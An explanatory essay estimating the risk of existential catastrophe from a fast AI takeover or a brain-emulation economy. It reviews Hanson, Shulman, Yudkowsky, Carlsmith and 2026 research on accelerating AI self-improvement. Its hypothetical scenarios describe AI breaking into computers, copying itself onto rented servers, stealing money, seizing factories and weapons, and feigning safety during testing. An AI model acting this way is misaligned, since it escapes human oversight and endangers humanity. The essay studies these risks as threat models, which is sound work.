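# How likely is existential catastrophe from a fast AI takeover or a brain-emulation transition?

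## What are the two scenarios, and what does each estimate measure?

The usual definition of an existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). It is an outcome that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, since humanity could eventually recover from either. The definition does include some outcomes that leave people alive. If machines with their own aims and no interest in ours came to run the world permanently, the surviving humans would have lost nearly all of their future potential.

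Advanced artificial intelligence is one of several proposed causes of existential catastrophe. Bostrom also lists nuclear war, engineered viruses and self-replicating nanomachines. Some people who worry about AI fear that one small project will suddenly outgrow everyone else. Others expect software copies of human brains to take over the economy, with dangers that have little to do with a runaway machine. Both groups give numerical estimates, and an estimate for one scenario is easily mistaken for an estimate of the other, or of AI risk as a whole.

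### The fast takeover

In a fast takeover, AI systems that begin with a tiny share of the world's resources gain control of the world within hours to months. This usually happens through a local intelligence explosion, often called "foom", in which one small project's AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined.

In one version of a fast AI takeover, a company of a dozen people has a program that is very good at improving programs, and sets it to work on its own code. Each new version finds improvements that the previous one could not have found, and after a few weeks the system is better than any human team at research, making money and breaking into computers. It spreads to other machines, pays people to do what it cannot do itself, and gains control of factories and weapons before any government understands what is happening.

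The catastrophe requires a system with both a bad goal and the power to act on it. In Bostrom's well-known example, the makers of a superintelligence give it the wrong goal by mistake. When asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom adds the condition that the machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to act on its goal, and foom is one account of where that power would come from.

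### The emulation transition

A brain emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces the workings of a particular scanned brain closely enough to behave as the brain's owner would. People design or train engineered AI, but they would make an em by copying a mind that already works, so in principle they wouldn't need to understand intelligence.

The emulation transition is the period in which brain emulations replace human workers and come to dominate the economy. Suppose a firm scans the brain of a very good software engineer and runs the scan as a program. The firm can copy the program like any other file, so by the next morning ten thousand copies of her are at work. Each has her skills and her memories up to the day of the scan, and each costs the firm only hardware and electricity. Its competitors scan their own best people. Human wages fall towards the cost of running a copy, and people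 who own no shares or land have little other income.

Nobody in this second story has to seize power. Firms keep the copies that work hardest and make more of them, and they drop the ones that want time off. After enough rounds of this the economy may be enormous and hold very little that anyone alive today would care about. Bostrom's name for an ending of this sort is a "whimper": a civilisation goes on, but drifts by degrees, and past recall, away from the things we value. (Sudden extinction is a "bang".)

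The two scenarios can overlap, because an emulation project might itself quickly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists a November 2008 blog post by Shulman, a researcher, titled "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". A "hard takeoff" is a sudden rise, or foom. A fast takeover and an emulation transition therefore differ partly in speed and partly in what the machines are made from, and an estimate can be about either.

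### What a probability means here

A probability for an AI takeover or an emulation economy is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly a person expects the event, given what they know, on a scale from 0 (certain not to happen) to 1 (certain to happen). Bostrom calls this the "best current subjective estimate". Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but there is no such record for AI takeovers or emulation economies.

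Bostrom's example is the first atomic test. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who had to decide did not know it. On this view, the risk was real in 1945 and later knowledge removed it. Two people with different knowledge or judgement can therefore hold different probabilities without either having miscalculated. Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly thought such a war "absolutely certain".

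Bostrom points out in a footnote that the odds at which a person would bet, a common measure of degree of belief, can't be used here because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Nor could anyone score the forecast afterwards.

A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. It is useful whenever a catastrophe needs two things to go wrong, because the chance of both is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first:

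P(takeover and destruction) = P(takeover) × P(destruction, given takeover)

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a small AI project takes over the world, and a 1 in 5 chance that humanity is destroyed if it does. Her probability for the whole disaster is 1/20 × 1/5, or 1%. Ben thinks a takeover is less likely, at 1 in 50, but that it would have a 1 in 2 chance of destroying humanity, and 1/50 × 1/2 is also 1%. They agree on the overall probability but disagree about both how likely a takeover is and how dangerous it would be. Ann would want to know why takeovers usually end well, while Ben would want to know why they are so rare.

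### The exchange of August 2010

The figures comparing the two scenarios come from a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the future of AI. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, the user XiXiDu (2010) asked what evidence supported the warnings of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). The institute, a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised money by arguing that superhuman AI would be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to make it benevolent. XiXiDu complained of probability estimates based on other estimates, and wondered why well-known thinkers outside the institute, including the economist Robin Hanson, seemed so calm.

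Hanson had already debated foom at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. When XiXiDu asked in the comments what Hanson thought of all this, two people answered.

A user named Unknowns said that Hanson put the probability of an AI "being able to foom and destroy the world" at about 1%, but still thought precautions were reasonable because the world was at stake.

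The other answers came from Shulman. He had contributed guest posts to the foom debate and published a paper in 2010 on how groups of copied emulations might evolve, so he knew Hanson's views on both scenarios. According to him, Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other AI, progress to be slow, and large organisations to mostly keep control of what they built, but still thought the remaining risk was worth working on. In a follow-up, Shulman said Hanson had given him an estimate of between 1% and 50% for existential risk from all AI causes.

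Shulman then corrected Unknowns, writing that the 1% was for AI from a very small group "fooming to take over the world", which would mean growing very quickly from a millionth or less of the rest of the world economy to something much larger. World output in 2010 was roughly $65 trillion, so a millionth of it is about $65 million a year, the revenue of a mid-sized company. A national programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be far too big to qualify.

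Both figures are second-hand. Unknowns and Shulman were each reporting, in a sentence or two, what they understood Hanson to think, and the meaning of a probability depends heavily on its wording. Shulman is the more reliable source because he got the wider estimate directly from Hanson and explained what Hanson meant by it. He was also publishing with the institute whose case was under discussion, but this probably didn't bias his account much, since he included Hanson's reasons for calm along with the larger number.

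### Why the two figures do not conflict

The economist's estimates of 1% and "up to 50%" are consistent, because the event he gives a 1% chance is only one of the ways the "up to 50%" event could happen. Shulman's reply listed several things that the 1% leaves out and ended the list with "etc.", so there may be more.

| Course of events | Part of the "about 1%"? | Part of the "1% to 50%"? |
|---|---|---|
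| A very small group's AI shoots up from a millionth or less of the world economy and destroys the world | Yes | Yes |
| AI from a large corporation or a government causes an existential catastrophe | No | Yes |
| Evolutionary competition among AIs destroys everything we value | No | Yes |
| An AI arms race leads to war, or to a fatal accident | No | Yes |

The wider estimate must be at least as large as the narrow one, as long as both measure catastrophes. How much of the total comes from a fast takeover that starts with a small group depends on which figure in the range Hanson would have chosen. The fast takeover would account for all of the risk if his total were 1%, a tenth if it were 10%, and a fiftieth if it were 50%. Over most of the range, this scenario, which the Singularity Institute had made famous, is a minor part of the AI risk Hanson saw.

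Shulman explained that Hanson was confident his estimate would end up somewhere between 1% and 50% after he had thought about it for longer. Hanson hadn't finished forming an estimate, so we can't take the middle of that range as his best guess. The arithmetic midpoint is about 25% and the geometric midpoint is about 7%, and nothing in the exchange favours one over the other.

The narrow figure is also ambiguous. Unknowns wrote of an AI that could foom and destroy the world, while Shulman wrote of one that fooms to take over the world. These events differ because a machine with good aims might take over without doing great harm, which is roughly what the institute hoped to bring about. If Hanson's 1% was for takeover alone, his probability of a catastrophe by that route was lower. It would be 0.2% using Ann's 1 in 5 chance of destruction. The exchange does not settle which he meant. I lean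 towards Shulman's wording for the size and speed of the project, which he specified with some care, and would leave the rest open.

Neither figure has a timeframe, though forecasts in this field usually do. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such forecasts, describes them as probabilities of human extinction from AI in a given timeframe. The timeframe matters because a one per cent risk by 2050 is a very different estimate from a one per cent risk over all time.

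The wider figure also depends on what its author would count as a loss. Shulman remarked that some people might differ from Hanson over the value of a "Darwinian" outcome, in which competition decides what sort of minds fill the future. Two people who agree on how likely that outcome is can still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe, because one may see it as the end of everything worthwhile and the other as a strange but acceptable successor to our world. According to notes from a later conversation with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson doubted that AI is much worse than other future scenarios in how much value it is likely to destroy. Someone can hold that view and still give a high absolute estimate if they think the other scenarios are bad too.

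### What the 80% is a share of

In his reply, Shulman also mentioned in brackets that Hanson expected 80% of AI to be brain emulations. Here Shulman used "AI" for any machine intelligence, including emulations, though he had earlier written of emulations coming "before AI". The 80% is the share of AI that Hanson expected to be emulations, not a probability of catastrophe or the share of the danger that comes from emulations.

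Conditional probabilities make the difference plain. Read the 80% as the chance that the first human-level machine minds are emulations, which fits with the rest of what Shulman reported, and suppose for the sake of the example that Hanson's total for AI catastrophe was 10%. Then

10% = 0.8 × P(catastrophe, given emulations first) + 0.2 × P(catastrophe, given engineered AI first)

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this. The total would be 10% if emulations carried a 12.5% risk and engineered AI carried none. It would also be 10% if emulations carried a 2.5% risk and engineered AI a 40% risk, but then four-fifths of the danger would come from engineered AI, which Hanson thought less likely to arrive first. To choose between these pairs, we need a separate estimate of how dangerous each path is if the world takes it, and the 2010 exchange doesn't include one.

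## How likely is one small AI project to outgrow the rest of the world?

Robin Hanson has long argued that a local intelligence explosion is very unlikely, and he has described the scenario more exactly than most people who fear it. He did so in his book *The Age of Em* and again in a 2017 blog post. Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) reprints the passage from the book.

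In Hanson's version of foom, a small team first finds a big improvement in the basic design of its AI system. The better system then helps the team find several related improvements. During this short period, everybody else, including rival AI teams, improves far less. Once the team has built all its discoveries into the system, the system beats the rest of the world combined at one key task. That task might be theft (taking resources from others while protecting its own) or innovation (making itself better at a wide range of mental work). Either skill lets it gather enough resources to take over. This process takes hours to months in Hanson's 2017 version and days to months in the book.

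He also allows for a version with no brilliant discovery, in which the system grows past a certain size and can then do far more than its share of resources would suggest.

A local explosion requires both very fast progress and a single project that leaves all the others behind. Machines could become much cleverer than people, even soon, and a world full of them could grow very quickly, without any one project pulling ahead. Thousands of AI projects could instead advance together, each keeping the others in check. People often offer evidence of fast progress as if it also showed that one project would outgrow the rest.

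### From a millionth to parity

A project with a millionth of the world's resources would have to double about 20 times relative to the rest of the world to match it, because 2^20 is about a million. To catch up in 90 days, the project would have to double every 4.5 days, and to catch up in one day, every 72 minutes. The world economy, growing at about 3% a year, takes about 23 years to double.

Growing relative to everyone else is harder if other people have good AI too. If the rest of the world doubles every month, it grows eightfold in 90 days. The project then has to grow about eight-million-fold, which takes 23 doublings, or one every 3.9 days.

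A project might not need as much money as the rest of the world to get its way. Hanson compares such a project to the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team had also had the means to conquer the world with it. Stealing existing factories and computers could also be faster than growing honestly. But the project would still have to end up with about half of the world's resources while the owners, many with AI of their own, tried to stop it.

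### Three rare things at once

Hanson's main argument is an outside view, a forecast based on how often similar things happened before. In a 2023 essay he pointed to three features that the crucial discovery would need, each of them rare and the combination rarer still. It would have to be a very large jump, though most technologies improve through many small steps. It would have to improve a broad range of abilities, though most inventions help with one job. And one project would have to keep it secret for a long time, though staff change employers and rivals copy what works.

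Discoveries with all three features are less rare if the features tend to occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that one important AI discovery in ten is a huge jump, one in ten is broad, and one in ten stays secret for long enough. If the features are independent, one discovery in a thousand has all three. But a method of self-improvement would probably be broad and cause a huge jump for the same reason. If half of the huge jumps are also broad, and a fifth of those stay secret, one discovery in a hundred has all three. Hanson's argument still holds after this correction, but it is considerably weaker than it would be if the features were independent.

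In 2023, Hanson put the probability of the whole nightmare scenario at "much less than one percent", lower than the roughly 1% that others reported for him in 2010. The scenario requires more than one project outgrowing the world. The AI must also become an agent that pursues its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice, even though they have every reason to test and monitor such a profitable product. Someone who gave a 5% chance to one project outgrowing everyone, and a 10% chance to all the further conditions, would arrive at 0.5% for the whole scenario. So Hanson's figure doesn't directly estimate the chance that one small project outgrows the rest of the world, and his probability for that must be at least as high.

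One of those further conditions looks easier to meet than it did in 2023. Hanson doubted that capable AIs naturally turn into agents, but companies have since built agents deliberately because customers will pay for software that carries out long tasks unattended. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous agents.

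*The Age of Em* compares the scenario to the plot of a comic book about a super-villain, then adds fifteen shorter arguments in a single paragraph. Several concern the history of AI research. Hanson writes that in sixty years of it, high-level architecture made only a modest difference to performance, and better algorithms mostly followed better hardware. He also denies that a few geniuses produce most research progress, and that intelligence is vastly more useful for research than for other work. The evidence for these claims may be weaker than the list suggests. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites don't support such strong statements, and Muehlhauser, who calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, agreed with the reader.

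### Is past growth the right comparison?

Hanson accepts that the transitions brought by the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry may each have come from one underlying innovation. But he says that in each case large parts of the existing world took off together, and no tiny part suddenly wiped out the rest. He projects from the pace of these transitions that the next would take roughly a decade, which would leave time for ordinary software testing to reveal AI systems with dangerous aims.

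The same history also gives reason for concern, because it shows that a small group can start a change that displaces almost everyone who lives differently. Modern humans may have started as a few thousand people in East Africa, and their descendants replaced every other kind of human. Farming began among small populations in the Middle East and left very few hunter-gatherers. Industry began in a country of several million. But these changes took generations or longer, which gave neighbours time to adopt farming or build their own factories, and industrial Britain never came close to outproducing everyone else combined. Three cases are also very little evidence for how long a fourth would take.

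In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the world's total research effort could grow at a rate with no historical precedent once AI does a sizeable part of it, and they expect a century of technological progress in under ten years. Total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, since it takes decades to raise and train a scientist. They estimate that the supply of mental work from AI grows more than 500 times faster. By their estimates, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms make each unit of it go three times as far, and improvements made after the main training add another factor of three. Together, these multiply to more than thirtyfold a year.

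This is a strong objection to treating past growth rates as a limit on future growth. It gives much less support to the idea that one project will outgrow the rest of the world, because the growth in chips and algorithms it relies on comes from an entire industry.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Hanson was looking at the wrong history, and argued this in their 2008 debate and again in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Firms and scientific communities improve their tools and institutions, but the brains doing the work have stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years. An AI that redesigns itself improves the intelligence it uses to make further improvements.

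The outcome then depends on the returns to reinvested intelligence. Suppose a system uses its abilities to make itself 10% more capable. The process speeds up if the extra ability lets it find the next 10% sooner, and slows down if the next 10% is too hard for the extra ability to compensate. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each fission triggers slightly less than one more on average, and multiplies if it triggers slightly more than one. He thought steady growth at a pace humans can follow was unlikely, because returns would have to fall at almost exactly the right rate. He expected self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate sharply.

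His evidence came largely from evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but humans can do far more. Natural selection produced the change within several million years, with no sign that each improvement took vastly more searching than the one before. So between ape and human, improvements to the brain don't seem to have brought sharply diminishing returns.

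Hanson, by contrast, thinks human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that humans succeeded mainly because they could share what they learned. A small improvement in their ability to copy one another might have carried them past a threshold after which knowledge accumulated. If he is right, the gap between apes and humans is evidence of what many minds can achieve by learning from each other, and a poor guide to what a lone AI in a laboratory could do. Neither account of human origins is clearly better supported, so the evolutionary argument doesn't settle how large the returns are.

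Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether one project's discoveries would spread to others. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI projects would differ so much in design that one could make little use of another's improvements. Hanson expected ideas to leak and projects to trade. The industry has developed mostly as Hanson expected. The leading companies train broadly similar neural networks and hire one another's staff, and methods that work at one company usually spread to others.

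### When a feedback loop runs away

Economists have since turned Yudkowsky's question into one about a single number, the returns parameter r. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A means the same chips can do twice as much. Researchers raise A, but they find the easy ideas first, so each further doubling takes more work. The parameter r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put in.

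While people do the research, more efficient software doesn't produce more researchers. Once AI does all of it, a doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers that the existing chips can run. If r is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for the ideas getting harder to find, and the next doubling comes sooner, with no new chips. If r is exactly 1, doublings arrive at a constant pace. Below 1, each takes longer than the last. In the simplest version of the model,

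growth rate of A = constant × A^(1 − 1/r)

The table gives a worked example of this, assuming the first doubling takes six months and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| r | Time for the 5th doubling | Time for the 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
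| 2 | 1.5 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Even with r at 2, they take twenty months, so an explosion within Hanson's time limit would require a fast start as well as a high r. If handing research over to AI made the first doubling eight times faster, the ten doublings in the bottom row would take about eleven weeks.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) judged that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, based on evidence of how much research effort has improved algorithms so far. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power, but Eth and Davidson thought developers could find ways around both obstacles.

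Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the likely size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), running a model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. They put the chance that AI able to do all AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years in one at about 20%. The 20% figure depends heavily on guesses about how far software can improve before it hits a physical ceiling. Davidson had estimated this by interviewing people about how much more efficient than a brain software could become, then asking others to review the answers. When readers replied that the true uncertainty was far wider than his range, he agreed that this was fair and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely.

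### How a shortage of chips could stop it

Limited computing power could end the process even if r is above 1, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a thousand times more AI researchers but the same number of chips, the researchers would have to wait a very long time to run their experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show several ways this can happen. In one, AI helps with only some of the steps in building a model. Suppose two steps each use 50 hours of computing time, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing. The total falls from 100 hours to just over 50, and speeding up the same step further saves almost no time. Progress comes in a spurt, then stops until AI also improves the other step.

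Another possibility is that new algorithms pay off only in bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on software efficiency A and training compute T like this:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better software raises capability, C, only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T squared, however good the algorithms become, until somebody builds more data centres. Some recent research suggests that algorithmic progress has been greater at large scale. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale simply because they kept scaling up. A laboratory short of chips would have reason to look for algorithms suited to smaller scale.

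The pace of training runs is a more direct problem for the fast version. According to The Indian Express, the AI company Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At roughly that pace, a project could train about three new models in 90 days. To grow a millionfold relative to the world in that time, it would need each new model to make it about a hundred times more powerful. It could make some gains between training runs by giving existing models better tools or by stealing chips, but this is very different from the continuous self-rewriting in the original story.

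The philosopher David Thorstad makes several of these points in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He objects that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest step in a process holds back the rest, and that physical resources run out. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often produced only roughly linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. He thinks the claim of runaway growth is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than its supporters have given.

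Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find carries less weight against the newer models than against an informal argument, because r already accounts for that difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues accept that ideas get harder to find in every industry economists have studied, including AI software. The dispute is over whether a growing supply of AI researchers can more than make up for it. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer, since r can be above 1 today and fall below it later. Even then, a temporary explosion might be enough for a takeover if it lasted long enough and happened in only one place.

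### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used published data to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI puts results from many tests on one scale. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the research staff and chips used to improve it, so they set the return to research, r, at about 1, the borderline between slowing down and speeding up.

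They also estimated that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the amount of effective research, which requires each point to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over roughly this period. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but even that would be a productivity gain of only 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5, less than the factor of 2 the loop needs.

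Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. By Cunningham's arithmetic, a loop that weak would correspond to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points, instead of fourfold. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore come from how much one trusts programmers' reports of their own productivity.

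There are good reasons for doubt. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

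METR produced much better evidence on 5 November 2026, after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that their overall judgement was a speed-up of about 2 times, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess was that help from AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

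This surprised even some people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The surprise is a reason to be less confident in estimates made before the report, including Naam's.

METR itself described limits to this finding. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other kinds of work, and progress in the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year, but said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the possible bottlenecks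 had changed several times during the review.

Progress can also speed up without the loop sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in staff or chips. Anthropic was adding computing power throughout, so a doubled pace is compatible with a loop that would die out without those additions. Conversely, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues mathematically that a system can cross into self-amplifying growth before any acceleration becomes visible. An outside observer therefore can't tell whether the loop sustains itself just from how fast the scores rise.

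People still seem essential to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

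Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's AI agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. If agents are taking the easy gains in AI research, the current acceleration could tail off once those gains are gone. However, success rates that double in seven months suggest that agents are also becoming capable of harder work.

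Cunningham and colleagues expect any runaway growth to appear first in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This is limited reassurance, because an AI in Hanson's scenario needs overwhelming superiority only at theft or innovation to take over. Breaking into computers is also easy to check, though turning stolen access into control of the physical world is not.

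The evidence on speed has moved against the sceptics, but it still falls far short of what the scenario requires. Two years of progress in one year is remarkably fast for an industry. But a project that starts with a millionth of the world's power and has 90 days to overtake the rest must double its relative power every four and a half days.

### Could one project stay ahead?

Public rankings show a close race. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and since then the top place has moved repeatedly between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Judging by that record, an important discovery would give its owner a lead of about three months, perhaps less.

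Public rankings leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's three unreleased models were all better than anything the public had seen, and Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is hard to detect without them. A company that used its best model for research and sold a weaker one could build a lead that wouldn't appear in the rankings. Its rivals can do the same, so unreleased models make the true gaps uncertain but don't show that any one company is far ahead.

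A more worrying effect of acceleration is that it turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose r is 2, as in the bottom row of the table, and every other developer follows the same path as the leader exactly three months behind. At the start, when doublings are six months apart, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as theirs. By the time the leader completes its tenth doubling, the others have completed only five, so its software is 32 times as efficient, although the delay is still three months. If growth had stayed at its original pace, the ratio would still be about 1.4.

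Whether a 32-fold advantage lets a project outgrow the rest of the world depends on how much computing power it has. A project with a millionth of the world's AI chips would have the equivalent of 32 millionths, which is still almost nothing. A company with a tenth of the chips would have more than three times as much AI labour as everyone else together. So in this simple model, a short lead can become decisive for a company with a large share of the world's chips, but it does very little for a small project.

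The leading AI companies are already much too big to be the tiny project in Hanson's story. World output is now near $120 trillion a year, and a millionth of that is about $120 million. In October 2026, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of coding-agent use used $23,000 worth a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to nearly $6 million, so about twenty such researchers would use a millionth of world output on agents alone. A small outsider could still find a method that makes all this spending unnecessary, but it would have to do so before the large laboratories, which have far more people and computing power for the search.

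All this suggests that the 1% estimate others reported for Hanson in 2010, for a project of a millionth or less, is more likely too high than too low. That estimate did not cover a large company or a government pulling ahead, so it is no reason to be equally calm about that. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs no new factories. If faster progress also required better chips and a larger industrial base, many firms and countries would share in it.

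Ideas that pass between developers would also spread the gains among them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes a model with several research groups, in which shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field even when no group could achieve this alone. Progress might then be explosive without any one group having it to itself.

The leading companies are now trying to share less. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts to METR's report in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He evidently believes that Anthropic knows something its competitors don't, and a local explosion requires that kind of secret. But he also believes that competitors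 could use the secret if they learned it, and Anthropic's researchers can take what they know to another employer.

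## If AI systems did pull ahead, how likely is it that humanity would be destroyed?

An AI project that outgrew the rest of the world would have the power to destroy humanity, but it would still have to use that power, and use it badly. Estimates of "AI risk" often merge four separate events:

1. a capability lead, in which some AI systems become much better than people, and than other people's AI, at activities that bring power, such as research, business or hacking
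2. an attempt to seize power, in which some of those systems try to gain control that nobody meant them to have
3. a successful takeover, in which they gain that control and keep it
4. extinction or permanent ruin

A lead doesn't have to produce an attempt. The best system in the world may simply do what its owners ask, and even a system with odd goals may have no use for power. An AI that only wants to finish this afternoon's accounts gains nothing by governing the world next year. (Its owners might use the lead to seize power for themselves, which is a different danger.)

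Takeover attempts can also fail. An AI might steal money and copy itself onto rented computers, but the bank could notice the theft and the hosting company could delete the copies. Even a successful takeover could leave people alive and prosperous if the AI's goals were good enough.

Permanent ruin could happen even if no AI tries to seize power. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes people handing decisions to AI because it is convenient, until AI has shaped every option they choose between. He warns that there may be no clear moment when they lose control. An estimate of the risk that AI seizes power leaves this possibility out.

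For ruin that does come through a takeover, the probabilities multiply:

P(ruin through takeover) = P(lead) × P(attempt, given a lead) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(ruin, given success)

The last three factors depend on what the AI wants, who can stop it, and what it does once nobody can.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in a chain like this one. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right.

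| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
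| Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and gave reasons for each number. Several of his doubts are about whether people would let things get that far. He thought ordinary testing would catch many dangerous systems before anyone used them, unless the systems successfully pretended to be safe. He also expected a good number of smaller accidents before any trillion-dollar one, so the damage in the fourth row would happen only if people ignored the warnings or handled them badly. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation, and thought the least careful developers would press ahead and pull others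 along.

Carlsmith settled on a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems would escalate to the disempowerment of humanity. He thought a world that had already failed at every earlier step would be in serious trouble. But damage on that scale is still far short of disempowerment. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Societies survive such losses and often change their laws afterwards.

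In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new numbers for the individual steps. Raising the alignment step (the third row) from 40% to 55% and the disempowerment step from 40% to 60% would give 10.6%. Many other combinations would too, and the implications depend on which steps changed. If he had only become more confident that powerful AI was coming, he would be no more worried than before about what happens once it arrives.

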